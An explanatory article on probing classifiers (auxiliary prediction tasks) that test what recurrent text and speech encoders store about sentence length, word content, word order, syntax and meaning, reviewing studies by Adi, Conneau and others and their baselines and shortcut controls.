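# Auxiliary prediction tasks as a test of what recurrent speech and language networks encode

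## What is a sentence vector, and how can a prediction task test what it holds?

An auxiliary prediction task is a small prediction problem that researchers use to find out what information a neural network keeps about its input. The network turns a whole sentence or utterance into a fixed-length list of numbers called a sentence vector (also an embedding or representation). A second, much smaller model, the probe, is given this vector and has to predict something the researchers already know about the sentence, such as how many words it has or whether its main verb is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the vector contains some information about that property.

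The method is also called a "probing task" or "diagnostic classifier". Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, dates what may be its first uses to 2015, on vectors for single words, and its more settled form to 2016–2018, when several groups turned to sentence vectors and recurrent networks. Recurrent networks have since become less common, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing what a network represents.

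### How a recurrent network reads

A recurrent network takes in a sequence one step at a time and carries a state, typically a list of some hundreds of numbers, from each step to the next. With text, each step brings one word in the form of a word vector, a list of numbers that stands for that word. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write the traditional update as

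h(t) = g(W x(t) + U h(t−1))

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t−1) is the state after the previous step, and h(t) is the new state. W and U are grids of weights that are learned in training and stay the same from step to step. The function g, for example tanh, squashes every component into a fixed range. The state starts at zero and has the same size after three words as after forty. The state after the last word can serve as the sentence vector.

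This plain design easily loses information about early words. Each step replaces the whole state with a newly computed one, so a feature of an early word survives only if the weights rebuild it every time. The network also has trouble learning that word 2 matters at word 30, because the error signal used to adjust the weights has to travel back through every step and usually shrinks on the way.

Gates are the standard remedy. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step and multiplies with some other quantity, so that all of it, none of it or a share of it passes. The long short-term memory unit (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997, keeps a memory cell c beside the state:

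c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) c̃(t)

h(t) = o(t) tanh(c(t))

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i how much of the new candidate content c̃ comes in, and the output gate o how much of the memory shows in the state. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) does without the separate cell:

h(t) = (1 − z(t)) h(t−1) + z(t) h̃(t)

Its update gate z mixes the old state and a new candidate h̃ in shares that add up to one. A reset gate, hidden inside the computation of h̃, can shut the old state out of the candidate altogether. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced this unit, and say that in preliminary experiments they got no meaningful result from a tanh unit without gates. (In their notation z is the share of the old state and not of the new one. The unit works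 the same way.)

The GRU and LSTM both add new content to the old instead of replacing it. To measure how much this helps, Chung and colleagues trained plain, GRU and LSTM networks of about equal size to predict raw audio. On one set of recordings, the average negative log-probability on test data, where lower is better, was 6.44 for the plain network, 3.59 for the GRU and 2.70 for the LSTM. The three performed similarly on music scores, so the advantage depends on the data. *LSTM* (2015), a comparison of LSTM variants, found that removing the forget gate significantly hurt performance on all three of its datasets.

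### A worked example of forgetting

A toy network with nothing to learn shows how a recurrent state can favour recent words. Its state is a running sum that fades by a tenth at each step, h(t) = 0.9 h(t−1) + w(t), where w(t) is the vector of word t. At the end of a 20-word sentence, the last word has a weight of 1. The first word has faded over 19 steps to a weight of 0.9 to the power 19, about 0.14. The last five words hold 47 per cent of the total weight, and the first five hold just under 10 per cent.

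If the factor is 1, nothing fades, but the state is then a plain sum, so the same 20 words give the same result in any order. When the factor is below 1, a word's weight depends on its position, so the state retains some trace of the order, but the early words contribute less.

A GRU can change how much of its old state it keeps at each step, but it still faces a trade-off. If its update gate keeps 99 per cent of the old state at every step, the information stored after the first word retains 83 per cent of its strength at the end of the sentence, but each later word enters at one hundredth of its strength. An LSTM sets its forget and input gates independently, so it could in principle keep all the old information and admit all the new. All of it would then accumulate in the same few hundred numbers, and whatever reads the state would have to separate it. Since each component has its own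 gates, a network can hold one feature for a long time in some components and follow the latest words in others. A state of fixed size therefore preserves some information better than other information, and training determines which.

### Encoders, decoders and the fixed-length vector

A network's training objective is the task for which it learns its weights. The classic setting for sentence vectors is the encoder-decoder. In Cho and colleagues' version, a recurrent encoder reads the source text up to an end marker, and its state at that point becomes the summary. A second recurrent network, the decoder, writes the output one word at a time from this summary, its own state and the previous word it wrote. Training adjusts both networks together to make the correct output more probable. If the correct output is the same sentence in French, the objective is translation. If it is the input sentence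 itself, the pair is an autoencoder, which needs no labelled data. After training, researchers can discard the decoder and keep the encoder as a general way to turn sentences into vectors.

The decoder gets all its information about the source from the summary, whose size is fixed. The tutorial *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) calls this worrying, since a sentence of 1 word and a sentence of 100 words get the same amount of room. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) reports the effect in an English-to-French system with a 1,000-component state. Its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, was 20.99 on sentences of 10 to 20 words and 13.92 on sentences of all lengths. A conventional phrase-based system scored 32.00 and 33.30 on the same two sets, so including longer sentences did not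 lower the score of every system.

One of their examples is about the difficulty of balancing access to licensed marijuana against a ban on cannabis businesses near schools and playgrounds. The network turned it into a French sentence about balancing the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection business, which kept the ideas of a balance, a child and a business but lost the marijuana. Cho and colleagues suggest that the network may "sacrifice" some topics in order to remember others. But they trained it only on sentences of up to 30 words, so the longest test sentences were also longer than any in its training data. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the network did worse on them because it was sacrificing topics or because it had not been trained on sentences that long.

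*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) provided better evidence for the bottleneck by removing it. The paper introduced attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's states at every position, and the improvement was most apparent on longer sentences.

An encoder produces one state per step, and turning these into a single vector is called pooling. The simplest way is to take the last state. One can also average the states, or take for each component the largest value it reaches anywhere in the sentence (max pooling). Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector*, compared last-state and max pooling on a bidirectional LSTM, which joins the states of one network reading forwards and another reading backwards. A further option is a learned weighted average,

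s = α(1) h(1) + α(2) h(2) + … + α(T) h(T)

in which a small extra network computes the weights α from the states and scales them to add up to 1. The survey *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021) also describes a version with separate weights for each component of the state.

Pooling also affects which words contribute to a sentence vector. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017) counted how often max pooling took a value from each word's state. Before training, the values came fairly evenly from all the words, with somewhat more from the first and last. After training on pairs of sentences that agree or conflict, they came mainly from the words that carry most of the meaning. What a test finds in a sentence vector therefore depends on both the encoder and its pooling.

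The usual alternative to a recurrent encoder is the bag of vectors, which is the average of the vectors of the words in a sentence. It ignores word order, so "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" get the same vector. It takes little computation, does well in many applications, and gives researchers a baseline for whatever an encoder is supposed to gain by reading words in order.

### Speech as input

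Speech gives a recurrent network a longer and messier sequence. Software first cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, called acoustic frames, and describes each with a few numbers, which in many of these experiments are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). To compute them, the software measures the frame's energy at different frequencies, groups the frequencies into bands spaced roughly as in human hearing, takes logarithms, and compresses the result with a cosine transform. The first dozen coefficients roughly describe the overall shape of the spectrum. Chrupała, Gelderloos and Alishahi (2017), in *Representations of language in a model of visually grounded speech signal*, used 25-millisecond frames starting every 10 milliseconds. For recordings of people reading captions aloud, they described each frame with 37 numbers, made up of 12 coefficients, the total energy and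 the rates at which these change.

Two seconds of speech produce about 200 frames, while the transcript might have six words. With the toy factor of 0.9 per step, the first frame would keep less than a billionth of its weight. Chrupała and colleagues shorten the sequence before it reaches the recurrent layers, keeping one of every two or three positions, and then combine the recurrent states using a learned weighted average.

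The frames don't mark where words begin. Phonemes are the sound units that distinguish one word from another in a language. In English, /b/ and /p/ are separate phonemes because "bat" and "pat" are different words. A phoneme usually spans several frames and sounds different from one speaker to the next. A text encoder receives words as input, but a speech encoder has to work out any phonemes and words from the signal, so its states may not contain them.

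### The test, step by step

Earlier work mostly judged sentence vectors by how well a system performed when it used them for tasks such as classifying film reviews or answering questions. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, found such comparisons too coarse to show what kind of information the vectors hold. In an example from Conneau and colleagues, a system may correctly label "A movie that doesn't aim too high, but it doesn't need to" as subjective, but nobody can tell which property of the sentence produced that label. Systems can also use shortcuts. Lai and Hockenmaier showed in 2014 that just looking for negation words gives good accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, so a vector could do well on that test while keeping little beyond the presence of a "not".

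Each auxiliary task tests whether a sentence vector holds one simple property, such as the tense of the main verb, which is one of the tasks of Conneau and colleagues. The researchers start with a trained encoder and freeze its weights. Otherwise the encoder might learn about tense during the test, and the result would not show what it had kept before. They run many sentences through the encoder and store the vectors. Separately, they label each sentence "past" or "present" from the text, here with the help of an automatic parser. They train the probe on some of the labelled vectors and score it on others that it has never seen, because a probe that had merely memorised its training examples would score perfectly on those examples. Adi and colleagues, whose own tasks concerned sentence length, words and word order, used 150,000 Wikipedia sentences for training, 25,000 for tuning the probe's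 settings and 25,000 for the final score.

That score is usually accuracy, the share of test sentences the probe gets right. When the property is a quantity, researchers can use a regression instead of a classifier, as Chrupała and colleagues did to predict the length of spoken utterances.

A probe's accuracy, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's hypothetical example, can't be judged high or low without a comparison. The least demanding comparison is the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. It is 50 per cent when there are two equally frequent answers, and it was 20.1 per cent in the length task of Adi and colleagues, which sorted sentences into eight ranges of length. A more demanding comparison gives the same probe a simpler vector, such as a bag of vectors, or the output of an untrained encoder, which is the same network with random weights.

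Whether a property counts as decodable can depend on the choice of baseline. In the experiments of Conneau and colleagues, a probe distinguished past from present tense in 88.1 per cent of sentences, using vectors from a bidirectional LSTM trained to translate English into French, with last-state pooling. That is well above the majority baseline of 50 per cent but slightly below the 89.1 per cent reached with a bag of vectors. The translation encoder's vectors do carry tense, but reading the words in order had not made it any easier for this probe to find. A property counts as decodable when a given probe predicts it better than the stated baselines do, so tense is decodable here if researchers state only the majority baseline, and not if they also include the bag of vectors.

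The experimenter must also choose a probe. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each component of the vector by a weight and adds up the products, then it picks the answer with the highest total. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) probe puts a hidden non-linear layer between the vector and the answer, so it can also pick up properties that depend on interactions between components. For example, no weighted sum of two components can separate the cases where they have the same sign from those where they don't, but a probe with a small hidden layer can do this easily.

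Adi and colleagues used an MLP probe whose hidden layer was as large as its input. For a sentence vector of 1,000 components and eight possible answers, such a probe has about a million adjustable weights, while a linear probe has about 8,000. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that large probes need more data and may learn the task themselves instead of revealing what the vector encodes. The second concern led researchers to build controls for the probe, such as tasks with random labels.

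### Present, readable, used

Adi and colleagues start from the premise that if one cannot train a classifier to predict a property from the vector, then the vector does not encode that property, or at least not in a useful way. The qualification matters because a vector can contain information that is hard to extract.

Another toy network shows the difference. Each word has a code w(t) from 0 to 9, and the state is a single number, h(t) = 0.1 h(t−1) + w(t). After the words 3, 1, 4 the state is 4.13, which holds the whole sentence in reverse order. A linear probe on this number can only set a threshold, so it can detect whether the last word had a code of 4 or more but cannot single out the sentences that began with a 3. Precision also limits what the state can hold. A standard 32-bit number holds about seven digits, so the first thirteen words of a 20-word sentence would be lost from the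 state itself.

The presence of a property in a sentence vector can be measured by mutual information, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property, however much computation that takes. By this measure, any encoder that gives every sentence a distinct vector keeps all the information in the sentence, so presence alone is a poor way to compare encoders.

Most of the experiments measure how easily a probe can read a property from the vector, which depends on the kind of probe and how much data it was trained on. Conneau and colleagues therefore say that success means the encoder stores "readable" information about tense. Failure is harder to interpret, because a linear probe may fail where an MLP probe succeeds, and both may fail if they have too few training examples. Barez and colleagues consider it an improper use of the method to conclude from low probe accuracy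 that a property is absent. The founding premise holds only in its weaker form, as a claim about whether the information is usable, and only for the kinds of probe that have been tried.

Probe accuracy does not show whether the network uses the information. The probe is trained after the encoder has finished training, and the probe's score does not measure the encoder's own output. An encoder trained to judge whether a review is favourable may retain the tense of the verbs simply because the word vectors contained it, and its judgement may never depend on tense. Belinkov notes that early studies often overlooked this distinction and took good probe accuracy as a sign of how the network performs its task. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to alter or delete it in the vector and see whether the network's output changes.

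## Do recurrent sentence vectors keep length, words and word order?

Adi and colleagues first released their study in 2016 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2017. They tested sentence vectors for three properties that any sequence has: its length, its items and their order. They compared the final state of an LSTM autoencoder with a bag of vectors.

An autoencoder needs a sentence's length, words and word order to reproduce it, so it should do well on a test of all three. The average of the word vectors scored well above the baseline on length and order, which is surprising because averaging divides by the number of words and ignores their sequence. Much of the study is about why this happens.

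### Building the three tasks

Adi and colleagues trained their encoders on 1 million Wikipedia sentences of 5 to 70 words. The autoencoder had one layer of LSTM cells for reading and one for writing. It received each sentence in reverse, a common practice at the time, so it read the first word last. For the averages, they trained word vectors with skip-gram, a method that adjusts each word's vector to better predict the neighbouring words. They built both systems with vectors of 100, 300, 500, 750 and 1,000 components, using the same size for words and sentences each time.

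The auxiliary tasks used 200,000 of the same sentences. In the length task, the probe receives only the sentence vector and predicts which of eight ranges the sentence's length falls in: 5–8 words, 9–12, 13–16, 17–20, 21–25, 26–29, 30–33 or 34–70. In the word-content task, it receives the sentence vector joined end to end with the vector of one word, and predicts whether the word occurs in the sentence. In the word-order task, it receives the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from that sentence, and predicts which comes first. Each sentence supplies one "yes" and one "no" example for each word task, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

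For word order, the "no" example is the same pair with the words swapped. For word content, a "yes" example can be any word of the sentence. Adi and colleagues took each "no" word from the words that served as right answers for other sentences, choosing one that did not occur in the sentence itself. They found that if they drew the "no" words at random from the whole corpus, the probe tended to memorise which words were usually right and which were usually wrong. For example, if "glacier" appeared in the training examples only as a wrong word, the probe could learn to answer "no" to the vector of "glacier" without using the sentence vector.

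This rule blocks the crudest shortcut, but probably not completely. "The" occurs in most English sentences, so it can rarely serve as the wrong word, and a probe may still gain some accuracy by answering "yes" to very common words. Giving the probe the word without the sentence would measure that gain. Adi and colleagues report a check of this kind for word order but none for word content. Later versions of the task avoid the problem by leaving the word out of the input and having the probe pick it from a fixed list.

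The word-content and word-order tasks also need a non-linear probe. A linear probe would add a score for the sentence vector to a score for the word vector, and that sum cannot show whether the two match. In the order task, each sentence appears once with each order of its two words, so its score would be the same both times and would not help the probe tell the orders apart. The MLP probe can detect such matches, but its number of weights grows quickly with vector size. With 1,000-component vectors, the probe for the order task has 3,000 inputs and a hidden layer of the same size, so it must learn about nine million weights from 300,000 examples.

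Adi and colleagues point out that all three tasks concern surface properties of the sentence. A vector could allow perfect scores on all three and still not help in finding the subject of the verb.

### Length

With enough components in the LSTM's vectors, the probe predicted the right length range for 82 to 87 per cent of sentences, against a majority baseline of 20.1 per cent. This result is better than it may look, because about half of all lengths between 9 and 33 words lie next to a boundary between ranges, and a probe that is off by one word will often pick the wrong range. Accuracy hardly changed from 300 components upwards, although the decoder's reconstructions kept improving. The study did not test an untrained encoder, so its results don't show how much of the length information comes from training and how much an LSTM with random weights would retain.

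An LSTM can count words because a memory cell can add a small amount at each word without forgetting the total. In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM to recall the middle word of a sequence and found that it did count. A linear regression from its memory cells to the number of words read so far explained 99.8 per cent of the variance. The network had to count to find the middle word, and an autoencoder has a similar need because its decoder must stop at the right length.

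The averages reached 45 to 65 per cent accuracy on the length task, depending on their size. Adi and colleagues had not expected averages to hold any information about length. One possible explanation is vocabulary, since words such as "which" and "whereas" are more likely in long sentences. To test this, they replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary and ran the task again. Accuracy fell only slightly, so the choice of words can't be the main source of the length information.

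Their explanation is the norm of the vector, meaning its length in the geometric sense, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components. Take word vectors with d components, and suppose that each component is an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ². In the average of n such vectors, positive and negative values partly cancel, and the variance of each component falls to σ²/n. The expected squared norm is the sum over all components, dσ²/n, so the norm itself is about

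‖s‖ ≈ σ √(d/n)

The norm shrinks as one over the square root of the number of words. It halves between 5 and 20 words, but falls by only about 24 per cent over the next 15 words and by less than 5 per cent between 30 and 33. Under the same assumptions, the norm typically varies between sentences of the same length by about 7 per cent for vectors of 100 components and 2 per cent for vectors of 1,000. In small vectors, neighbouring length ranges therefore overlap for long sentences, while short sentences remain easy to tell apart. Adi and colleagues plotted the norm of their 300-component averages against sentence length and found that it fell, with the curve flattening for longer sentences.

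Real word vectors do not have a mean of zero, however. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, measured five sets of English word vectors and found that all the words in a set share a sizeable common vector. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, which are close to those of Adi and colleagues, the common vector had a norm of 1.25 and the average word a norm of 2.32. Averaging cancels the differences between words but leaves the common vector μ as it was, so the expected squared norm becomes

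‖μ‖² + V/n

where V is the mean squared distance of a word from the common vector. With these figures the norm would fall by only about 13 per cent between 5 and 20 words, and by about 2 per cent between 20 and 35. (The estimate is rough, because Mu and Viswanath averaged over the vocabulary, and in running text common words count for more.)

This weakens the norm as a cue but does not remove the information. The distance between the average and the common vector still shrinks as one over the square root of n, and a probe with a hidden layer can learn to compute that distance. A linear probe could do little with either quantity. If words are drawn independently, the averages for short and long sentences are centred on the same point and differ only in how widely they scatter around it. A weighted sum of components cannot detect that difference, so the 45 to 65 per cent result depends on using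 an MLP probe.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Bag-of-n-grams Representation's Properties Based on Textual Reconstruction*, ran a smaller experiment of the same design but added the word vectors instead of averaging them. As expected, the norm of the sum grew with the number of words. An MLP probe identified the correct length range for 66 per cent of sentences from the sums and 90 per cent from the 256-component vectors of a GRU autoencoder. The sentences and length ranges differ from those of Adi and colleagues, so only the gap between the two systems can be compared. It is about as large as in the original study.

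Text length also affects averaged states in networks that are not recurrent. Researchers had used averaged states of DeBERTa, a transformer network, to judge whether online writing is becoming more uniform. The usual measure is the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If all texts share a common vector and the rest cancels out as texts get longer, long texts will have similar vectors whatever they are about. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. The average cosine between comments rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150.

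An earlier study by Liu reported that conservative users' comments on Reddit grew more alike after late 2022, while liberal users' comments changed far less. Replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length reproduced 81 per cent of that difference. The effect depends on the encoder. It also appeared with one of the two encoders trained for sentence similarity, but hardly at all with the other.

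### Which words

Every vector Adi and colleagues tested gave better-than-chance accuracy on word content, but here the simple average beat the LSTM by a wide margin at 100 and 300 components.

Part of this advantage may come from how the task presents the word. An average is the sum of the sentence's word vectors divided by the number of words, and the probe receives the word to look for as the same vector that went into the sum, so it only has to detect an overlap. An LSTM passes each word through its gates and mixes it with the state before storing it, so the probe has to learn how this changes the word's vector. A lower score for the LSTM could therefore mean that the words are harder to read from its vector, rather than that fewer of them are stored there.

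The LSTM's word-content accuracy generally rose with the number of components in the sentence vector, peaked at 750 and dropped at 1,000. But its BLEU score, which here measures how closely the decoder's output matches the original sentence, kept rising. The decoder is also a language model, predicting each word partly from the words it has already written. Adi and colleagues suggest that the two measures diverge because a larger decoder can predict more words this way, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to supply them.

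That may be right, but the averages have no decoder, and they also lost accuracy above 300 components. It is also not clear that larger averages contain less information. If word vectors were random and independent, the overlap between an average and one of its own words would exceed the chance overlap with other words by a factor of about √(d/n), where d is the number of components and n is the number of words in the sentence. For a 20-word sentence, the factor is 3.9 with 300 components and 7.1 with 1,000, so the larger average should make the task easier.

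The probe may also have caused the drop at 1,000 components. Going from 300 to 1,000 components raises the number of weights in its hidden layer from 360,000 to 4 million, while the number of training examples stays the same. The skip-gram vectors themselves may have got worse at the larger sizes too. The experiment does not separate these causes, so the drop is weak evidence about what the LSTM encoder keeps.

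In all the models, word-content accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as sentences got longer. For averages, the factor √(d/n) implies a decline, since each word contributes a smaller share and is mixed with more other words. The LSTM has to fit more words into the same state. But if limited room were the only cause, the smallest LSTM vectors should have lost the most accuracy. They seemed to lose it more slowly than the large ones, though they also started from a lower level and so had less accuracy to lose.

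Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2017) noted in *Analysis of sentence embedding models using prediction tasks in natural language processing*, a follow-up to the first study, that accuracy also depends on how common a word is. With Huang and colleagues' summed vectors, the probe was right 97 per cent of the time about the 100 most frequent words, but only 60 per cent about words ranked from 500 to 1,000. Very common words might be easy because their vectors are distinctive or because "yes" is usually a safe answer for them. A word-only check would have measured how well the shortcut of answering "yes" works.

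*Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) measures directly which kinds of words are lost. It trains a decoder to rebuild the input text from the final state of a frozen Mamba model, a newer kind of language model that also carries a state of fixed size from word to word. It then compares the rebuilt text with the original, sorting the results by part of speech and by names of people and places. The method needs no list of wrong words, but it brings back the difficulty with BLEU, because a decoder that has learned the language can fill in words that the state did not contain.

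### Order

The probe put two words in the right order 91 per cent of the time when given the LSTM's 1,000-component vectors. It was right 70 per cent of the time when given averaged word vectors, even though averaging discards word order.

Adi and colleagues suspected that the probe could often guess the order of two words from their word vectors alone, since "however", for example, tends to come early in an English sentence and "respectively" tends to come late. To test this, they trained and tested the probe without the sentence vector. Accuracy fell by only about 3 percentage points for the averaged word vectors, so nearly all of the probe's success with them came from general patterns of English word order that it had learned from its training examples. The drop was large for the LSTM, so its sentence vector does hold information about the order of the words in that particular sentence.

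The remaining 3 points for the averages come from the sentence vector. Adi and colleagues think that the presence of other words may change which order is likely. If a sentence contains "bitten", "dog" and "man", it helps to know whether it also contains "by". An average can include this information without encoding word positions.

The baseline of 50 per cent is therefore too low for this task. A classifier given only the skip-gram vectors of the two words scores roughly 67 per cent, and only accuracy above such a score is evidence that a sentence vector stores word order. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the GRU autoencoder reached 78 per cent on word order. Their summed vectors, which cannot store order either, scored between 70 and 83 per cent depending on how many words separated the pair. Without a test on the pair alone, it is hard to say how much order their GRU kept.

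### Shuffled sentences

A recurrent encoder trained on English may also have learned to store sentences efficiently by relying on the usual patterns of English word order. If so, its vectors should encode sentences less well when those patterns are gone. To test this, Adi and colleagues randomly shuffled the words within each sentence and repeated all three tasks. They did not retrain the encoders, which had been trained only on sentences in their natural order.

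For the averages, shuffling left the length and word content scores unchanged, because an average does not depend on word order. The word order score dropped to 50 per cent. In a shuffled sentence "however" is as likely to come late as early, so knowing which two words are in the pair no longer helps to predict their order, and the average contains no other information about it. This confirms the result of the earlier check with a different method.

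The LSTM encoder's accuracy on all three tasks was comparable to that on normal sentences, apart from a small but consistent drop on the word order task. This drop could mean that the encoder depends slightly on natural word order, but the task is also harder because the probe can no longer rely on typical English word order. Adi and colleagues conclude that the encoder stores sequences in a general way and makes little use of the ordering patterns in its training sentences.

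When the 1,000-component autoencoder had to reproduce shuffled sentences, its BLEU score fell from 32.5 to 8.2, but probes could still read sentence length, words and word order from its vectors about as well as before. Adi and colleagues infer that the decoder holds most of the language-specific knowledge. If so, BLEU is a poor guide for choosing an encoder, because much of the score can come from the decoder's knowledge of which words usually follow which.

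The shuffled sentences also help with a weakness in the design. All the sentences in the auxiliary tasks, including those for the final score, came from the encoders' training text. Adi and colleagues chose them deliberately, to test each encoder on what were presumably its best vectors. The test sentences were new to the probe but not to the encoder, which might have stored them better than it would store unfamiliar ones. Shuffling turns nearly all of them into sequences that are new to the encoder. Its accuracy barely changed, so familiarity with particular sentences probably did not contribute much. The words and lengths were still familiar, though, so the result doesn't show how the encoder would handle a different vocabulary or sentences of more than 70 words.

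Liu and colleagues found something similar in LSTMs trained directly to recall the middle word of a sequence. They tested every LSTM on random strings of rare words. With 50 hidden units, an LSTM trained on random words managed sequences of 10 words, and one trained on newspaper text with its words shuffled managed 20. One trained on the same text in its normal order recalled the middle word perfectly in sequences of up to 160 words.

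Natural language had thus helped the network learn a skill that also works on strings with no grammar. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the patterns of language offer partial solutions early in training, such as guessing frequent words or phrases, which the network can improve on before it has learned to recall. Natural sentences may likewise have been important for training an autoencoder, even if it can also store shuffled ones.

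### An encoder trained to predict the neighbouring sentences

Adi and colleagues also tested an encoder with a different training objective, which Kiros, Zhu and colleagues had introduced in *Skip-Thought Vectors* in 2015. A skip-thought encoder reads one sentence of a book, and two decoders use its vector to predict the sentences before and after it. The encoder is never trained to reproduce its input, so the vector needs to keep only what helps predict the neighbouring sentences.

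The probes gave these accuracies on normal and shuffled sentences:

| Skip-thought vectors | Length | Word content | Word order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 82.1% | 79.7% | 81.1% |
| Shuffled sentences | 68.2% | 76.4% | 76.5% |

On normal sentences, the vectors keep much of the information about length, words and word order, even though the encoder is not trained to reproduce its input. They scored about as well as the larger autoencoders, except on word order, where they scored lower. Shuffling the words affected them much more than it affected the autoencoders, and Adi and colleagues conclude that this encoder is specialised for natural text.

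The drop in word-order accuracy is the weakest evidence for that conclusion. Accuracy should drop for any encoder when sentences are shuffled, because the two words being compared no longer give clues to their order. The probe can then beat 50 per cent only by using the sentence vector, so its 76.5 per cent accuracy with skip-thought vectors means that they record the order of arbitrary strings fairly well.

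The 13.9-point fall on the length task is harder to explain away, since shuffling a sentence does not change its number of words. Perhaps the encoder mainly captures features that go with length in normal prose, such as a second clause, and shuffling makes them unrecognisable. That would fit an encoder that has to predict what comes next in a story, where an exact word count is of little use, but none of the three tasks tests this explanation.

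The comparison also cannot show that the training objective made the difference, because the encoders differed in other ways. Kiros and colleagues trained theirs on 74 million sentences from about 11,000 novels, with an average of 13 words per sentence, while the autoencoders learned from Wikipedia, the source of the test sentences. The skip-thought encoder uses GRUs rather than LSTMs, and its vectors have 4,800 components, nearly five times as many as those of the largest autoencoder. It learned only 20,000 words. For other words, Kiros and colleagues fitted a linear map that converts vectors from a separate, much larger collection into ones the encoder can read, so the encoder may have received only approximate vectors for some words in the Wikipedia sentences. Adi and colleagues call the comparison "unfair" for such reasons and present it as a demonstration of the method. Attributing the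 difference to the objective would require training the same network on the same text twice, once to repeat each sentence and once to predict its neighbours.

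## How are tests of syntax and meaning built so that simple cues cannot solve them?

A probe can often put two words in the right order without the sentence vector, as Adi and colleagues found when they removed it. Tests of syntax and meaning allow more such shortcuts. Longer sentences usually have deeper parse trees, some verbs appear mostly in the past tense, and a word inserted into a sentence at random often makes an odd pair with its neighbour. In 2018 Conneau and colleagues published ten auxiliary tasks designed to rule out these shortcuts, and researchers still use them in 2026.

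### The ten tasks

The sentences come from a large collection of books and have 5 to 28 words. For tasks that need grammatical labels, Conneau and colleagues took them from the Stanford Parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure.

Two tasks test for surface information, which can be identified from the words without any knowledge of grammar. In the sentence length task, the probe predicts which of six length ranges the sentence falls into. In the word content task, it predicts which of 1,000 mid-frequency words the sentence contains. For "The captain folded the map again", the correct answers are the range that includes six words and "captain", if that word is on the list.

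Three tasks concern syntax. In the swapped-words task, also called "bigram shift", Conneau and colleagues exchanged two neighbouring words in half of the sentences, producing examples such as "What you are doing out there?". The probe must distinguish these sentences from intact ones.

The tree-depth task uses the parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones, down to single words. Depth is the length of the longest path from the top of the tree to a word, and ranges from 5 to 12 in this task. A sentence that ends "my past, my fears, and my thoughts were my business" has 22 words and punctuation marks but a depth of only 5, because most of its phrases are side by side rather than nested. "I know you think he lied" is much shorter, but it has three clauses, each nested inside the one before.

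The third syntactic task, top constituents, is to identify only the sequence of constituents at the top of the tree. For example, "Then very dark gray letters on a black screen appeared." consists of an adverb phrase, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. The 19 most common sequences are separate answers, and a twentieth answer covers all the others.

The remaining five tasks count as semantic. In three of them, the probe predicts the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, and whether its direct object is singular or plural. For "The dogs chased a cat", the answers are past, plural and singular. In the replaced-word task ("semantic odd man out"), one noun or verb has been replaced with another in half of the sentences. For example, "was real or a ploy" becomes "was real or a spoonful". In the inverted-clauses task, half of the sentences have their two main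 clauses in the wrong order. For example, "It was late, but she kept reading" would become "She kept reading, but it was late".

Conneau and colleagues grouped tense and number with meaning because many encoders receive each word as a single unit and have no access to endings such as "-ed", so they must rely on what the word denotes. Tense and number could equally count as grammar, and the researchers concede that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

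### Closing the shortcuts

The sentence vector is the probe's only input in all ten tasks, so the probe cannot predict the answer from separate word vectors, as it could in the word-order task of Adi and colleagues. The drawback is that the word-content task has 1,000 possible answers.

Each task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for the final score. Conneau and colleagues wanted enough data to train an MLP probe. They also balanced the answers so that a probe would gain nothing by favouring a common one, but the balance is not exact. Always giving the most common answer scores 20.0 per cent on the six length ranges and 17.9 per cent on the eight tree depths, where perfect balance would give 16.7 and 12.5 per cent.

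For tense and number, no word is a target in more than one of the three sets. If "whispered" is the main verb of a training sentence, it is never the main verb of a test sentence, so memorizing that "whispered" is past tense does not help the probe on the test set.

For the tree depth task, Conneau and colleagues chose sentences so that depth and length were not correlated. A classifier given only sentence length scored 18.1 per cent on this task, barely more than it would by always guessing the most common answer, so the sampling worked. The same classifier scored 56.5 per cent on tense, so past and present sentences in the collection evidently differ a little in length. None of the safeguards controls for this difference.

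The replaced-word task has the most elaborate protection. The new word must form pairs with the words before and after it about as frequent as the original pairs, so "a spoonful" should be roughly as common as "a ploy". In their version of the task, Ravishankar, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019), in *Probing Multilingual Sentence Representations With X-Probe*, allow the logarithms of the two frequencies to differ by at most 1. If they used natural logarithms, one pair can be up to about 2.7 times as common as the other.

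The swapped-words task has no such matching. Swapping two neighbouring words mostly creates word pairs that are rare in English, and a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in a sentence got 63.8 per cent right. A score in the low sixties is therefore not evidence that an encoder is sensitive to syntax beyond neighbouring words.

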